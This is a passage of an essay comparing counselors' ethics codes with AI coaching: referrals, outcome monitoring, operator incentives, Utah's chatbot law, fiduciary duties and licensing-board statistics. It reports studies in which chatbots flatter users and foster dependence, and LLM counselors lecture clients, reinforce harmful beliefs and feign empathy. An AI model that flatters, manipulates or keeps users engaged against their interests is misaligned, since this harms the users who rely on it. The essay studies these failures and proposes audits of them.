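Opponents of values referrals worry that rejection may harm the client. The ACLU's *Ward v. Wilbanks, et al* argues that it could greatly harm a student struggling with his sexuality. Ward's client avoided this rejection because the school reassigned him before they met, but a client who has already told a counselor about his relationship will probably guess why she is sending him away. He may also live in a town with no other counselor. Lambda Legal (2011), which opposed Keeton, holds that counselors may hold any beliefs but must not impose them on clients.

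Ward's lawyers emphasized the counselor's freedom. ADF's *6th Circuit to EMU* argues that public universities shouldn't make students violate their religious beliefs to get a degree. That argument barely addresses the client, but Sutton thought a client might get better help from a counselor more suited to discussing the client's relationship. He cited no evidence that this client got better help.

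Sutton's argument is stronger when the concern is that a counselor will steer the client. A counselor who disapproves of a client's relationship may sincerely try to put her disapproval aside and still respond selectively, as Carl Rogers seems to have done. A referral would at least end her influence, but the ban on values referrals prevents it, and the client may never learn that she disapproves.

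But a right to refer can also give a counselor more power over a client she already has. Suppose a woman has seen the same counselor for a year about depression and begins to think about leaving her husband. If the counselor says she can't keep working with her if she chooses divorce, the woman has to weigh losing a counselor who knows her well when she decides about her marriage. The ACA's rule forbids this, but Tennessee's law allows it because the law covers any client whose goals conflict with the counselor's principles, however long they have worked together.

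One compromise would let counselors decline certain goals before treatment starts but require them to stay neutral, or get help doing so, once it has begun. A counselor could state on her website which kinds of work she doesn't take on. Clients would then lose less by going elsewhere, and wouldn't have to confide in her first. Some would still feel rejected, and in a small town the statement might leave them without a counselor.

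The profession also has trouble applying its rule evenly. Several of Ward's professors said that a student could refer a client who wanted conversion therapy, and Sutton took this as evidence that the code allowed values referrals. The professors could have answered that a counselor who declines to provide a treatment she considers useless or harmful is making a clinical judgment. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what the profession considers harmful at the time, the difficulty Justice Gorsuch raised in *Chiles v. Salazar*. A counselor who objects to a client's goal can often find a clinical reason, or say that she lacks the competence to help with it, and the word "solely" in the code leaves room for this.

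### Recognizing that counseling isn't helping

The duty to stop unhelpful treatment depends on somebody noticing that the treatment isn't helping. The counselors' code requires counselor and client to review their plan regularly, but the counselor may be the wrong person to judge. In a 2005 study, Hannan and colleagues found that therapists rarely foresaw which of their clients would get worse.

Routine outcome monitoring uses a questionnaire, rather than the counselor's judgment alone, to check whether a client is improving. The client rates his symptoms and daily life before each session or every few weeks. Software compares his scores with the usual course of clients who started at a similar level and alerts the counselor if he is doing much worse than expected. She can then ask him what is going wrong, change the treatment or refer him.

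Trials of these systems have generally found modest benefits for clients' symptoms, though some have found none. A counselor can ignore the alert or explain it away.

False alarms make it hard to turn an alert into an automatic referral. Suppose 16 of a clinic's 200 clients will get worse. The alert system flags 12 of them, but also flags 37 of the other 184, or about a fifth.

| | Will get worse | Won't get worse | Total |
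|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 37 | 49 |
| No alert | 4 | 147 | 151 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The system has identified three-quarters of the clients who will get worse, which is far better than missing nearly all of them, but only about one in four alerts is correct. If every alert led to a referral, the clinic would end 37 counseling relationships that were working along with the 12 that were failing.

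When a client's scores trigger an alert, it makes sense for the counselor to discuss it with him, but she also interprets it. She may tell him that he feels worse because he is finally facing his problems. This is sometimes true, but it is also an effective way to keep a client. The clinic could limit her influence by showing the client his own scores and sending every second alert to a supervisor. He could then decide to leave without having to persuade her that the treatment had failed.

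Monitoring limits steering only by making it harder for a counselor to keep a client who is getting worse. If a counselor talked a client into leaving her husband and the client then slept better, the software would not send an alert.

### How an AI coach hands a user on

An AI coach's emergency hand-off has four steps: detecting the danger, sending a message, putting the user in touch with a person, and following up.

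A company usually has software check users' messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and must choose how sensitive to make it. If the software is not sensitive enough, it misses people who describe their plans indirectly. If it is too sensitive, a user who says her commute is killing her gets a crisis message, and she may learn to phrase things more carefully or ignore the next crisis message.

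The message that follows might give the number of a crisis line, ask whether the user is safe and explain why the ordinary conversation has stopped. Its wording matters because an abrupt change from a warm coach to a standard notice can make the user feel abandoned, much as the ACLU feared clients would feel when counselors refuse to see them. But if the coach resumes the conversation afterward, the user may keep talking to software when she needs a person.

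A referral brings in another helper only when the user contacts a person, and an AI coach that just gives a phone number leaves the user to do that alone. She may be ashamed, afraid that someone will call the police, or unwilling to repeat her story to a stranger. A company can make contact easier by offering to connect her directly or by alerting someone she has chosen in advance. Grow Therapy's system pauses the conversation and notifies the client's therapist, but a company that sells coaching without therapy has no therapist to notify.

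An AI coach could follow up on a referral by asking the user the next day whether she reached anyone and, if not, what stopped her. A company that only counts how often its software displayed a crisis number doesn't know how many users called it. To learn whether one message works better than another, the company would have to assign messages at random and then either ask users afterward or arrange with a crisis service to count the calls. Users who don't answer the follow-up may be the ones who most needed help, so the company should report their number separately.

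California's SB 243 and New York's law on companion chatbots now require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.

These laws address the serious danger that a user may be about to harm himself, but counselors' duties to refer cover much more. An AI coach can comply fully with the laws while advising a user on an eating disorder it isn't equipped to handle, or while keeping him talking for a year without benefit. A crisis referral also may not end the coach's influence, because the user can usually return to the same conversation the next day.

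In theory, it is easier to make an AI coach stay within its competence than to make a counselor do so, who must rely on conscience. A company can list subjects that the coach must refer elsewhere, as Grow Therapy does with medication and trauma, and test whether it does so. But the code also requires counselors to stop working with a client who declines a referral, and applying this rule to an AI coach would be harsh. A user who can't afford treatment for her eating disorder might lose her only source of encouragement. The coach could instead refuse to discuss food but keep helping with her sleep, although the two problems often can't be separated.

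Values referrals also work differently for an AI coach. Tennessee's law protects a counselor's conscience, whereas a company that makes its coach decline certain goals is protecting its own policies. If a company doesn't want its coach to help users with religious fasts, the coach could decline openly and tell a user where else to look, or it could accept her goal and then bring up the health risks every time she mentions it. The open refusal is better because she knows about it and can choose another service. Even so, a popular coach that refused many lawful goals would influence what many people attempt.

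### When coaching doesn't help

The duty to stop unhelpful treatment has the weakest equivalent in AI coaching. A client could talk to Grow Therapy's coach every day for six months, feel no better, and never be referred, because she never asked for anything outside the coach's limits or seemed to be in danger.

An AI coach is well suited to monitoring outcomes. It can ask a user every two weeks how she is doing, keep a complete record of her answers, and compare them with those of similar users. If a woman has been trying to walk every evening but is walking no more than she did three months ago, the coach could tell her so and say that this kind of coaching may not suit her. It could then suggest joining a walking group, seeing a doctor if something physical is stopping her, or giving up the goal.

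The questions should be asked outside the coaching conversation, because she may answer more cheerfully than she feels if the coach has just praised her for checking in. They should cover both her mood and the goal she chose at the start, including whether she still wants it. Otherwise, a coach that had persuaded her to care about something else could appear to have succeeded.

A company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason not to build an AI coach that reports honestly on a user's progress, because a user who learns that she is getting nowhere may cancel. The company can also mistake her loyalty for benefit, since its staff can see daily use more easily than whether she followed through on a plan, such as taking a walk. A counselor has the same conflict of interest, but she usually has limited hours and may have a waiting list, so she can replace a client who leaves. An AI coach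 can take on new users without losing existing ones, so the company loses revenue whenever someone leaves.

Companies that also sell therapy have the opposite incentive, and their coaches may refer users to the company's own therapists too readily. The counselors' code bans commissions and limits when counselors can refer clients to their own practices. A coaching company could follow the same principle by taking no payment for referrals, or at least by listing outside services beside its own and telling users what it earns from each.

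An outside auditor could check whether an AI coach ever suggests that a user try a different kind of help or stop altogether. She could open twenty accounts, have simulated users report no progress for twelve weeks and record when the coach first makes either suggestion. She would need a second group whose members improve steadily, because a coach that tells everyone to see a therapist in week three isn't responding to their progress. Some users in each group could also mention that they are thinking of canceling. If the coach then described their progress more favorably, the company would need to explain why.

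## Boundary rules and the rule against imposing values

A counselor who is in love with her client, or who owes him money, has her own reasons to care what he decides. Boundary rules forbid or restrict the relationships that create such reasons. A counselor with no such relationship may still want her client to live as she thinks he should, so the counselors' code also has a rule against imposing values.

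### What the codes restrict

The American Counseling Association prohibits sexual or romantic relationships with current clients, their partners and their family members, both online and in person. The ban on relationships with former clients lasts five years after the last professional contact. After that, counselors must still record in writing, before a relationship begins, whether it could exploit or harm the former client. Counselors also may not take on former sexual or romantic partners as clients or have personal social media relationships with current clients.

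A counselor who hopes to date her client has a reason to find fault with his marriage. Without the five-year wait, she could start preparing for the relationship while she was still treating him.

Money can distort her judgment in similar ways. A counselor may barter, taking goods or services instead of a fee, only if the client asks, the arrangement doesn't exploit or harm him, and other professionals in the community accept the practice. The counselor and client must put the terms in a written contract. If a roofer who wants to talk about leaving his trade pays for his sessions by repairing her roof, she has an interest in his staying in the trade until he finishes the repairs.

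The code sets no fixed limit on gifts. The counselor has to weigh a gift's value, the client's reasons for giving it and her own reasons for wanting to accept or refuse it. The code recognizes that a small gift is a sign of respect in some cultures, so a flat refusal could insult the client.

Counselors may not solicit testimonials from current or former clients. The American Psychological Association bars psychologists from requesting them from current therapy clients, or from anyone else whose circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence. Clients can't easily refuse a favor to someone who knows their secrets. Once they have written that the sessions changed their lives, they may also find it harder to admit that the sessions have stopped helping.

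The psychologists' code gives the fullest account of multiple relationships. A psychologist enters a multiple relationship when she has a professional role with a client and also has, or promises, another role with the client or someone close to him. She must avoid the relationship if she could reasonably expect it to impair her objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. The code expressly allows other multiple relationships, which matters in a small town where the only psychologist may sing in a choir with some of her clients.

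Most boundary rules can be applied without knowing what a counselor said in a session. They remove some of her reasons to steer a client for her own benefit, which is useful because such steering is hard to detect. They don't prevent steering that brings her no benefit.

### Clear prohibitions and matters of judgment

An outsider can often check whether a counselor broke a clear prohibition, since text messages may prove an affair and bank records may reveal a commission. Deciding whether a gift was too valuable or a friendship with a former client was "potentially harmful" takes judgment, and sensible reviewers may disagree.

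Clear prohibitions also forbid some harmless conduct. A counselor who once saw a man for three sessions about exam nerves may not date him four years later, even if neither remembers much about the sessions. The profession accepts this because, if the rule exempted harmless relationships, the counselor would have to judge whether her own qualified.

The counselors' code requires a written record for some matters of judgment. Before attending a client's wedding or buying something the client sells, a counselor must, where feasible, write down her reasons, the likely benefit and the consequences she expects. A reviewer can at least check whether she wrote the note and compare it with what happened.

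Surveys of how often therapists break these rules are most informative about sexual contact. In anonymous American surveys since the 1970s, a small percentage of therapists have admitted sexual contact with a client, men more often than women, and later surveys have tended to find lower rates. Therapists may have behaved better, or they may have become less willing to admit to what many states had made a crime. Far more therapists report accepting small gifts or attending clients' events, but the codes often permit both, so those figures don't show how often therapists break the rules.

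A survey can't measure the imposing of values in the same way. A therapist knows whether she has slept with a client, but she may not know that she has been encouraging him to leave the church.

### The rule against imposing values

The counselors' code requires a counselor to be aware of her own values, attitudes, beliefs and behaviors and to avoid imposing them. It also forbids her to refer a client elsewhere because she disapproves of his goals.

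The code doesn't define "imposing." A counselor who tells a client he would be wrong to put his mother in a nursing home has clearly broken the rule. It is less clear whether a second counselor has broken it if the client asks what she did and she says she cared for her own mother at home. A third counselor gives no opinion but asks about the client's guilt far more often than about his exhaustion. She may influence him more than either of the others, and she might never think the rule applied to her.

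Other parts of the code give a reviewer slightly more to check. Counselors must explain the goals and techniques of their services, draw up a plan jointly with the client and review it regularly. If a client's plan is to find a way of caring for his mother that he can keep up, and the notes six months later are all about his guilt, a reviewer can ask whether he or the counselor changed the focus.

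A counselor can also impose the values in the code itself. The code lists autonomy among its basic principles and describes it as "fostering the right to control the direction of one's life." Many clients want that control. But a woman who believes her family should have a large say in whom she marries may feel pushed by a counselor who keeps asking what she wants for herself. Both could cite the code, the counselor for its principle of autonomy and the client for its instruction to respect the diversity of clients.

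The code doesn't require counselors to be neutral about everything. It prohibits them from using a technique that substantial evidence suggests is harmful, even if the client requests it.

### The operator's interests

In AI coaching, the conflicting interests belong to the operator, the company that offers the coach to the public, since the coach itself has no use for gifts and can't fall in love with a user. A subscription resembles a counselor's fee, which the codes allow. A company that charges a flat monthly price gains when a user renews, but longer conversations raise its computing costs without earning it anything extra. A company that sells advertising can gain from every additional minute. Either may also want to sell the user's messages or train a model on them.

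An AI coach can come to serve these interests without anyone instructing it to. If people prefer a coach that agrees with them, a company that keeps whichever version brings them back more often will end up with a more agreeable coach.

The rules for counselors suggest some rules for operators that an outsider could check.

| Rule for counselors or psychologists | Operator's interest | Possible rule for an AI coach |
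|---|---|---|
| No romantic or personal relationship with a client | Users who feel attached may stay longer | The coach doesn't play a friend or partner, even when a user asks |
| No commissions for referrals | Payments from sponsors | The company takes no payment for anything the coach recommends |
| No soliciting testimonials from clients | App store ratings | Neither the coach nor the app asks users for a review |
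| Ask for private information only when it benefits the counseling | Messages to sell or train on | The company uses messages only to run the coach, unless the user separately agrees |
| No role in which a financial interest is likely to impair objectivity | Renewals and time spent | The company doesn't choose between versions by renewals or time spent |

Some of these rules would change ordinary business practice. Many apps ask for a rating just after a user has successfully finished something. For an AI coach, that might be just after the user has confided in it and felt better. A counselor who asked a client for a rating at that point would be violating her profession's code of ethics.

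The last rule would be the hardest to accept. People also come back to a coach because it helps them, so a company that ignored renewals would lose some information about quality. It could still count renewals for its accounts, but choose between versions by users' progress toward the goals they set. An auditor could check the records of past comparisons to see which measures the company had used. The company might evade the rule by using a substitute that rises and falls with renewals, such as users' star ratings.

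### Advertising and user data in Utah

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, has rules for two of these interests. As passed in 2025, it allows advertisements in the conversation if the chatbot clearly labels them and discloses any business relationship behind them. The supplier may not use what a user types to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. If a user writes that she hasn't slept for a week, the supplier may show her the same labeled mattress advertisement it shows everyone, but may not target her with it because of what she wrote.

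That rule is well aimed because it prevents a company from profiting directly from what a user confides. But it exempts advertisements for the chatbot itself, which are the most valuable kind for a company that relies on subscriptions. The company may therefore use the woman's messages to decide when to offer her a more expensive plan, perhaps just after she has said that she has nobody else to talk to.

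The ban on selling users' messages and health information mostly concerns third parties and has exceptions, such as when a healthcare provider requests the information with the user's consent. It doesn't stop the company itself from studying the messages to find out which replies bring people back.

The law doesn't cover ordinary habit coaches, so the main alternative is general consumer law. DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025) points out that state attorneys general can use their broad consumer protection powers against chatbot companies. These powers would help most where a company had misled people about a sponsor or about its use of their data.

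A legislature could go further and prohibit manipulative engagement, meaning tactics that keep people using a product against their own wishes or interests. Whether anyone could enforce the ban would depend on its wording. A ban on replies that discourage someone from ending a conversation would be much easier to test than a ban on "fostering dependence", which would require a judgment about each user. An investigator could say goodbye to the coach a hundred times and count how many replies included pleas to stay, attempts to make her feel guilty or new topics meant to keep her talking.

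### Agreeing with the user

The best experimental evidence that a chatbot can influence someone by agreeing with her comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users said they had done. The models did so 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deception, lawbreaking or other harm. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60.

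The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Fortune (2026) reports that 1,605 of them responded to imagined situations. The other 800 took part in a live conversation. According to The Decoder, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In one example, a user hadn't invited a sibling to a family event. The sycophantic model supported the decision and praised how the user had communicated it. The non-sycophantic model called the exclusion unjustified and asked the user to consider the sibling's side.

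After a single conversation, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also wanted to keep using the model. A preprint of the work with the same title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, 2025), reported two experiments. It gives apologizing, putting things right and changing one's own behavior as examples of repair, and adds that participants trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers as better. It describes the result as "perverse incentives," because a company that gives people what they prefer will give them more agreement.

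The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the style of reply caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the difference was due to flattery, because the comparison model in the example wasn't neutral and told the user that the exclusion was unjustified. Some of the difference may therefore come from the comparison model pushing people toward apologizing, and a model that only asked questions might have produced results between the two. The researchers treat repairing the relationship as the better outcome, which is usually right, but some people have good reasons not to make up with a relative.

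The experiments also measured intentions just after a conversation, so they can't show whether anyone failed to apologize the following week. Wanting to use a model again is only a first sign of dependence.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed people for longer. Over six months, they interviewed 18 American adults who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, speaking to each at least once. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork and gradually moved on to personal matters. One realized this only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much.

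Participants valued being able to talk immediately, cheaply and without being judged. They also described becoming dependent on the chatbot and hearing only their own side confirmed, and some kept using it despite knowing this. Several had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. One said she couldn't pay $200, or even an online therapy company's reduced rate. Her continued use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it had manipulated her.

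Vecchione and colleagues conclude that companies design these systems to deepen engagement. The interviews are evidence that users feel this effect, but they can't show what a company was trying to maximize. The study also can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers interviewed 18 people whom they chose for already using chatbots this way.

A rule against imposing values wouldn't prevent any of this. A coach that agrees with everyone imposes nothing, at least in the usual sense, but its users still leave more certain than they arrived. A developer who took the rule to mean that the coach should never challenge a user would make the problem worse.

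### Giving a model the code

A company might try to solve these problems by putting the code of ethics in the language model's instructions. The closest evidence on this approach comes from *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, October 2025).

The researchers spent 18 months observing seven peer counselors, who were volunteers or workers trained in cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) but without a clinical license. The peer counselors wrote instructions telling models to act as CBT counselors, tested them on themselves in 110 sessions, and revised the instructions as they went. They discussed what they saw in weekly meetings. The researchers gave no advice on the instructions.

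The researchers then had a model produce replies for 27 sessions, using public transcripts of real conversations between clients and human peer counselors. Three licensed psychologists looked for breaches of professional ethics in the replies. The team listed 15 risks based on the psychologists' reviews and the peer counselors' discussions.

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience |
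| Poor collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting" |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias |
| Safety and crisis management | Harming users who know too little to correct errors; mishandling crises; exceeding its competence; abandoning the client |

The risks under poor collaboration are the most relevant to steering clients. One psychologist said that the model imposed solutions without asking for more context, and another said that it would "lecture the client into change." The model's long replies made this worse by leaving clients less room to work things out for themselves.

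The model could also steer clients by agreeing with them. One client wrote that her father seemed to wish she had never been born. The model replied that she had shared a very significant pain, and repeated that she felt seen as a burden. The psychologists thought she was out of touch with reality and that the model had reinforced a harmful belief. A coder using the MITI might well have recorded this reply as a good reflection. The psychologists could be wrong about the father, whom they never met, but a counselor could have acknowledged her pain and also asked what he had done to make her believe this.

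Cultural bias came closest to imposing values. A client from the Global South wrote that she had disobeyed some rules and that her mother was hurt to find out. The model told her that her worth didn't depend on what other people did or said. A peer counselor described a similar case in which the model kept returning to independence and personal boundaries, even though the user was worried about her role in her family. Many American counselors might have given the same answer, and the code's emphasis on autonomy wouldn't have stopped them.

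Some of the findings are more debatable. "Gaslighting" included a case in which the model told a peer counselor that their own actions contributed to the problem. Such a statement can be cruel and false, but it can also be true, and CBT regularly examines how people's behavior keeps their problems going. The practitioners also objected to phrases such as "I understand," arguing that software has no self that could understand. Whether or not these phrases count as deception, they can make users trust a suggestion more than they otherwise would.

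The study shows that instructions based on a respected therapy don't reliably produce ethical counseling. The peer counselors' instructions were about CBT, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model receives the ethics code itself. It also describes kinds of failure without reporting how often each occurred. The psychologists' comments refer to "the chatbot," so they evidently knew they were judging one. In the simulated sessions, the model answered clients who had been talking to someone else, so this study also has the problem of fixed replies.

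The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, and companies have since replaced all of them. When Indian researchers scored newer models with detailed instructions on motivational interviewing, the models did very little persuading. Excessive agreement has been more persistent. Cheng and colleagues found it in many kinds of conversations in 2026, and Grow Therapy found it in a coach whose instructions psychologists had written.

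Even a model that followed instructions perfectly could obey only part of the code. It could avoid asking the user for a testimonial, but it couldn't stop its operator from selling the transcript. The operator may also instruct it both to respect the user's goals and to encourage her to upgrade, in which case the code is only one of several requests the model has to weigh.

A developer could test this fairly cheaply by running the same simulated clients through a coach with its usual instructions, one that also had the full code, and one that had a short list of specific rules instead. Reviewers who didn't know which coach was which would count unrequested advice, agreement with one-sided accounts and attempts to sell. Half of the conversations should include an instruction to promote renewals, to see whether the code still made a difference.

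The developer would also need to keep the text up to date, since both American codes are under revision. NBCC reports that the counselors' association plans a shorter code, with separate guidelines on subjects such as AI that it can change more quickly. Those guidelines may be more useful to a developer than the code if they include instructions for particular cases.

### A duty of loyalty

Iftikhar and colleagues recommend certification, regular audits and penalties for AI systems marketed for mental health. Some legal scholars have proposed a broader obligation for companies that hold people's private information. Jack Balkin suggested treating these companies as "information fiduciaries." A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests ahead of her own in the matters he has entrusted to her. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty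 that would also govern how companies design their products.

Such a duty would prohibit operators from designing an AI coach to benefit themselves at the user's expense. It could cover tactics no legislator had thought of, which is its main advantage over a list of prohibitions. If Utah had such a duty, a company that timed its sales offers to a user's loneliest moments would have trouble defending the practice, even though the advertising rule has an exception for the company's own product.

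Lina Khan and David Pozen, the best-known critics, were writing mainly about social networks. They argue that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business built on advertising can't be loyal to its users without becoming a different business. They also fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as limiting their size.

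The objection about shareholders seems answerable, since directors already have to obey laws that cost money, and for-profit clinics employ counselors who owe duties to their clients. But in a clinic, the duty falls on a person who can refuse a manager's instruction and who risks her license if she doesn't. A coaching company has no such person unless the law requires one. The objection about advertising is stronger, but it applies less to AI coaches than to social networks, because subscriptions can fund a coach. If the duty made advertising-funded coaching impossible, many users would be no worse off, though those who can't afford a subscription might lose the only coach they have.

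A more serious difficulty is defining loyalty. If it means serving a user's best interests, a company could decide that exercise is good for her and claim a duty to keep pushing it. The law would then authorize the steering it was supposed to limit. It would be safer to impose a duty to serve the goals she has chosen and leave her free to change them. Courts would still have to judge each case, mostly from records the company keeps, so a legislature would do well to enact specific bans first and rely on the general duty for whatever the bans miss.

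Loyalty also covers only conflicts between the company's interests and the user's. It would have done little to help the woman who had hurt her mother and got advice about self-worth, because nobody profited from that advice.

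## Complaints, discipline and liability

Licensing boards and courts enforce the rules against exploiting clients or imposing values on them, but usually only after someone complains. The client therefore has to notice that something went wrong, trace it to the counselor and find evidence for it.

### One complaint from start to finish

The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates 15 professions in the United Kingdom, including practitioner psychologists but not counselors. Its *Fitness to Practise Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) explains how it handles complaints.

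Suppose a woman spent a year in therapy with a clinical psychologist who kept bringing up her brother's faults. She stopped speaking to her brother. Two years later she regrets it and thinks the psychologist talked her into it.

She can complain online, by post or by email. Staff first check whether the HCPC can deal with the matter. It can act on misconduct, incompetence, a criminal conviction or caution, ill health, or a decision by another regulator. It doesn't settle disagreements with a psychologist's professional decisions, so her complaint may go no further if she writes that his advice about her brother was wrong. She would probably have a better chance if she wrote that he kept pressing her after she asked him to stop.

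Investigators then collect evidence and decide whether it could show that the counselor is unfit to practice. His notes may say only that the client "set a boundary" with her brother. Unless someone recorded the sessions, investigators have little to compare with the notes except her memory.

If the complaint meets the HCPC's threshold, the psychologist has 28 days to respond. A panel of a legally qualified chair, another psychologist and a layperson then reads the papers in private. The panel judges whether the HCPC has a realistic prospect of proving the allegation at a hearing, but doesn't decide what happened.

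Hearings are usually public. If a second panel finds that his fitness to practice is impaired, it can caution him, put conditions on his work, suspend him, strike him off the register or take no action. The HCPC's tribunal service publishes the decision. He can appeal to a court, and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the HCPC, can challenge a decision it considers too lenient.

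The HCPC has no power to order compensation or a refund for the woman, or to make him apologize. But research for the Professional Standards Authority found that people complained mainly to protect future patients, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *Patients need clearer, more accessible complaints systems* (2025). One service user quoted in the Authority's *Barriers and enablers to making a complaint* (2025) didn't want compensation even mentioned, and said, "I want someone else to get a better standard of care."

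In the most serious cases, a panel can suspend or restrict a psychologist while the investigation continues. Panels granted 203 of the 239 applications for these interim orders in 2024–25. An interim order is the step most likely to protect the psychologist's current clients, but a complaint about a lost brother would probably not qualify for one.

### How complaints end

The HCPC received 2,409 complaints in 2024–25. It also closed 1,408 cases that year, some of which had begun earlier.

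| How the case ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed before reaching the first panel | 949 | 67% |
| Closed by the first panel | 244 | 17% |
| Hearing ended without action | 67 | 5% |
| Removed for a fraudulent or incorrect registration | 2 | 0.1% |
| Sanction | 146 | 10% |

Of the 146 people who received sanctions, panels struck off 59, suspended 47, cautioned 20 and put conditions on the work of 7. The other 13 agreed to leave the register. Conditions were the least used sanction, but they may be the most useful for steering a psychologist's work, because a panel could require a supervisor to listen to recordings of the psychologist's sessions.

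These figures cover all 15 professions, including paramedics and dietitians. Psychologists had the highest rate of complaints, with about 11.5 in every 1,000 facing at least one during the year, so their share of sanctions may also differ from the average.

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences is closer to the American boards discussed earlier, because it licenses professional counselors, marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and educational psychologists. Beaver, Hall and Castleberry (2026), in *Enforcement Update*, report that it received 3,050 complaints in the year to June 2026. That was 30 percent more than the year before and 62 percent more than three years earlier. (Their memo gives smaller increases because it divides by the later total instead of the earlier one.)

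The board closed 1,039 complaints without an investigation and 1,710 after one. It referred 19 to the state attorney general, whose office brings formal disciplinary cases, and issued 18 citations. That is about one referral or citation for every 82 complaints.

The Californian and British rates aren't directly comparable. The Californian figure counts referrals to the attorney general, which only begin a disciplinary case, while the British figure counts completed cases. Also, many British cases start with a report from an employer or from the professional concerned.

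A board has to close a true complaint that it can't prove, so a low rate of discipline doesn't show that most complaints are unfounded. Outcomes also seem to depend heavily on who complains. Social Work England's *Fitness to practise referrals and outcomes data* shows that from April to June 2025, the regulator closed 97 percent of complaints from the public at the first check, compared with 41 percent of those from employers. Members of the public may more often complain about decisions they dislike, such as one about a child's care. But employers can also supply records and witnesses, which a client who was alone with her counselor usually can't.

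### How long complaints take

California's board took an average of 73 days to close a complaint. Nearly all of these complaints ended without discipline, so the average is a poor estimate of how long a serious case takes.

British cases can take years. The Professional Standards Authority's *Health and Care Professions Council Performance Review 2025/26* reports that the HCPC had 4,318 open cases at the end of that year, of which 2,399 (56 percent) were more than a year old. Auditors examined 42 closed cases and found significant, avoidable delays in 42 percent, including some with no meaningful activity for hundreds of working days. The Authority concluded that the HCPC had failed its standards for handling cases promptly and for supporting the people involved, some of whose emails went unanswered.

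Delay makes steering especially hard to prove. A bank record or a text message still means the same thing three years later, but the woman's memory of how her psychologist talked about her brother will have faded. If she and her brother have since made up, her memory will probably have changed too.

The procedure also discourages people from complaining. The Professional Standards Authority's *Let's talk about handling complaints in health and social care* reports that both professionals and the public can find the procedure "hostile" and worry about the repercussions. Healthwatch Kingston notes that people often turn to a regulator only after trying everything else. A client who has told a psychologist her secrets has particular reason to hesitate, since the psychologist may have to discuss them in his defense.

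### Which conduct boards punish

HCPC's *Fitness to Practise Data ‘Concerns this year’ Supplementary Report 1* (2026) sorts the complaints that passed the first check in 2024–25 by subject. The table combines its figures for professionals who trained in the UK and those who trained abroad. Some complaints fall under more than one heading.

| Subject of complaint | Professionals |
|---|---|
| Professional practice | 721 |
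| Behavior | 636 |
| Communication and information sharing | 442 |
| Criminal matters or conduct | 379 |
| Record keeping | 185 |
| Raising concerns, safeguarding and risk | 170 |
| Health | 156 |
| Professional boundaries | 108 |
| Regulatory issues | 45 |

The list has no heading for undue influence. Staff might file the complaint about the brother under professional practice, communication or boundaries, so people could be complaining about steering without the list showing it. The HCPC therefore couldn't easily find out how common such complaints are, or whether they ever lead to a sanction.

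In California, much of the enforcement concerns criminal convictions and continuing education. The board received 956 cases about criminal convictions and referred 95 of them, or about 10 percent, to the attorney general, compared with 0.6 percent of ordinary complaints. It also issued 119 citations with fines to license holders who failed audits of their continuing education, more than six times as many as it issued over complaints. Of 58 professional counselors selected for recent audits, 44 percent failed.

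The board can easily prove these breaches. Court records prove a conviction, and a counselor either has certificates for her 36 hours of courses or doesn't. Pursuing these cases is a sensible use of a small staff, and convictions can be serious. But discipline then depends on both how easy conduct is to prove and how much it harms clients.

Even sexual misconduct can be hard to prove. Hospitals and clinics in California must report certain actions they take against therapists to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The board's *Statistical Report on 805 Reports* for 2025 includes an associate social worker whose employer reported them for alleged sexual misconduct with a client. The board closed the case for lack of evidence. A complaint that a counselor asked the wrong follow-up questions would have even less evidence to support it.

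Studies of discipline against American counselors and psychologists have generally found similar kinds of misconduct, especially sexual and other multiple relationships, crime, incompetence and lapses in paperwork. These cases may also involve steering that goes unrecorded. A counselor who sleeps with a client may have spent months persuading her that her husband didn't understand her, but a board needs to prove only the sexual relationship and will probably record only that.

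### Why a persuaded client doesn't complain

A client who has been persuaded thinks the decision was her own. If the woman had remained glad to be rid of her brother, she would have credited her psychologist with helping her see the truth about him, and she might have recommended the psychologist to friends.

Complaints can therefore fall as steering becomes more effective. Suppose two counselors each press 100 clients toward the same decision, and one in ten of the clients who notice the pressure complains to a board. The first counselor is clumsy, so 50 clients notice and 50 go along with her, and the board receives five complaints. The second is subtle, so only ten notice and 90 go along, and the board receives one complaint. Anyone who judged the two by their complaints would prefer the second, even though she steered more clients.

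Clients report harm more often in surveys than through complaints. When researchers ask people who have had therapy whether it had lasting bad effects, a small minority usually say yes. If a state's counselors saw 500,000 clients a year and harmed only one in a hundred, 5,000 people would have grounds for complaint, which is more than the total number of complaints California's board receives in a year.

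But these surveys also depend on the client's own judgment. A client may blame the therapist for an illness that was getting worse anyway, and one whose therapist talked them into a decision may report no harm. Harm and steering overlap only partly, so even a perfect count of harmed clients wouldn't measure how many were steered.

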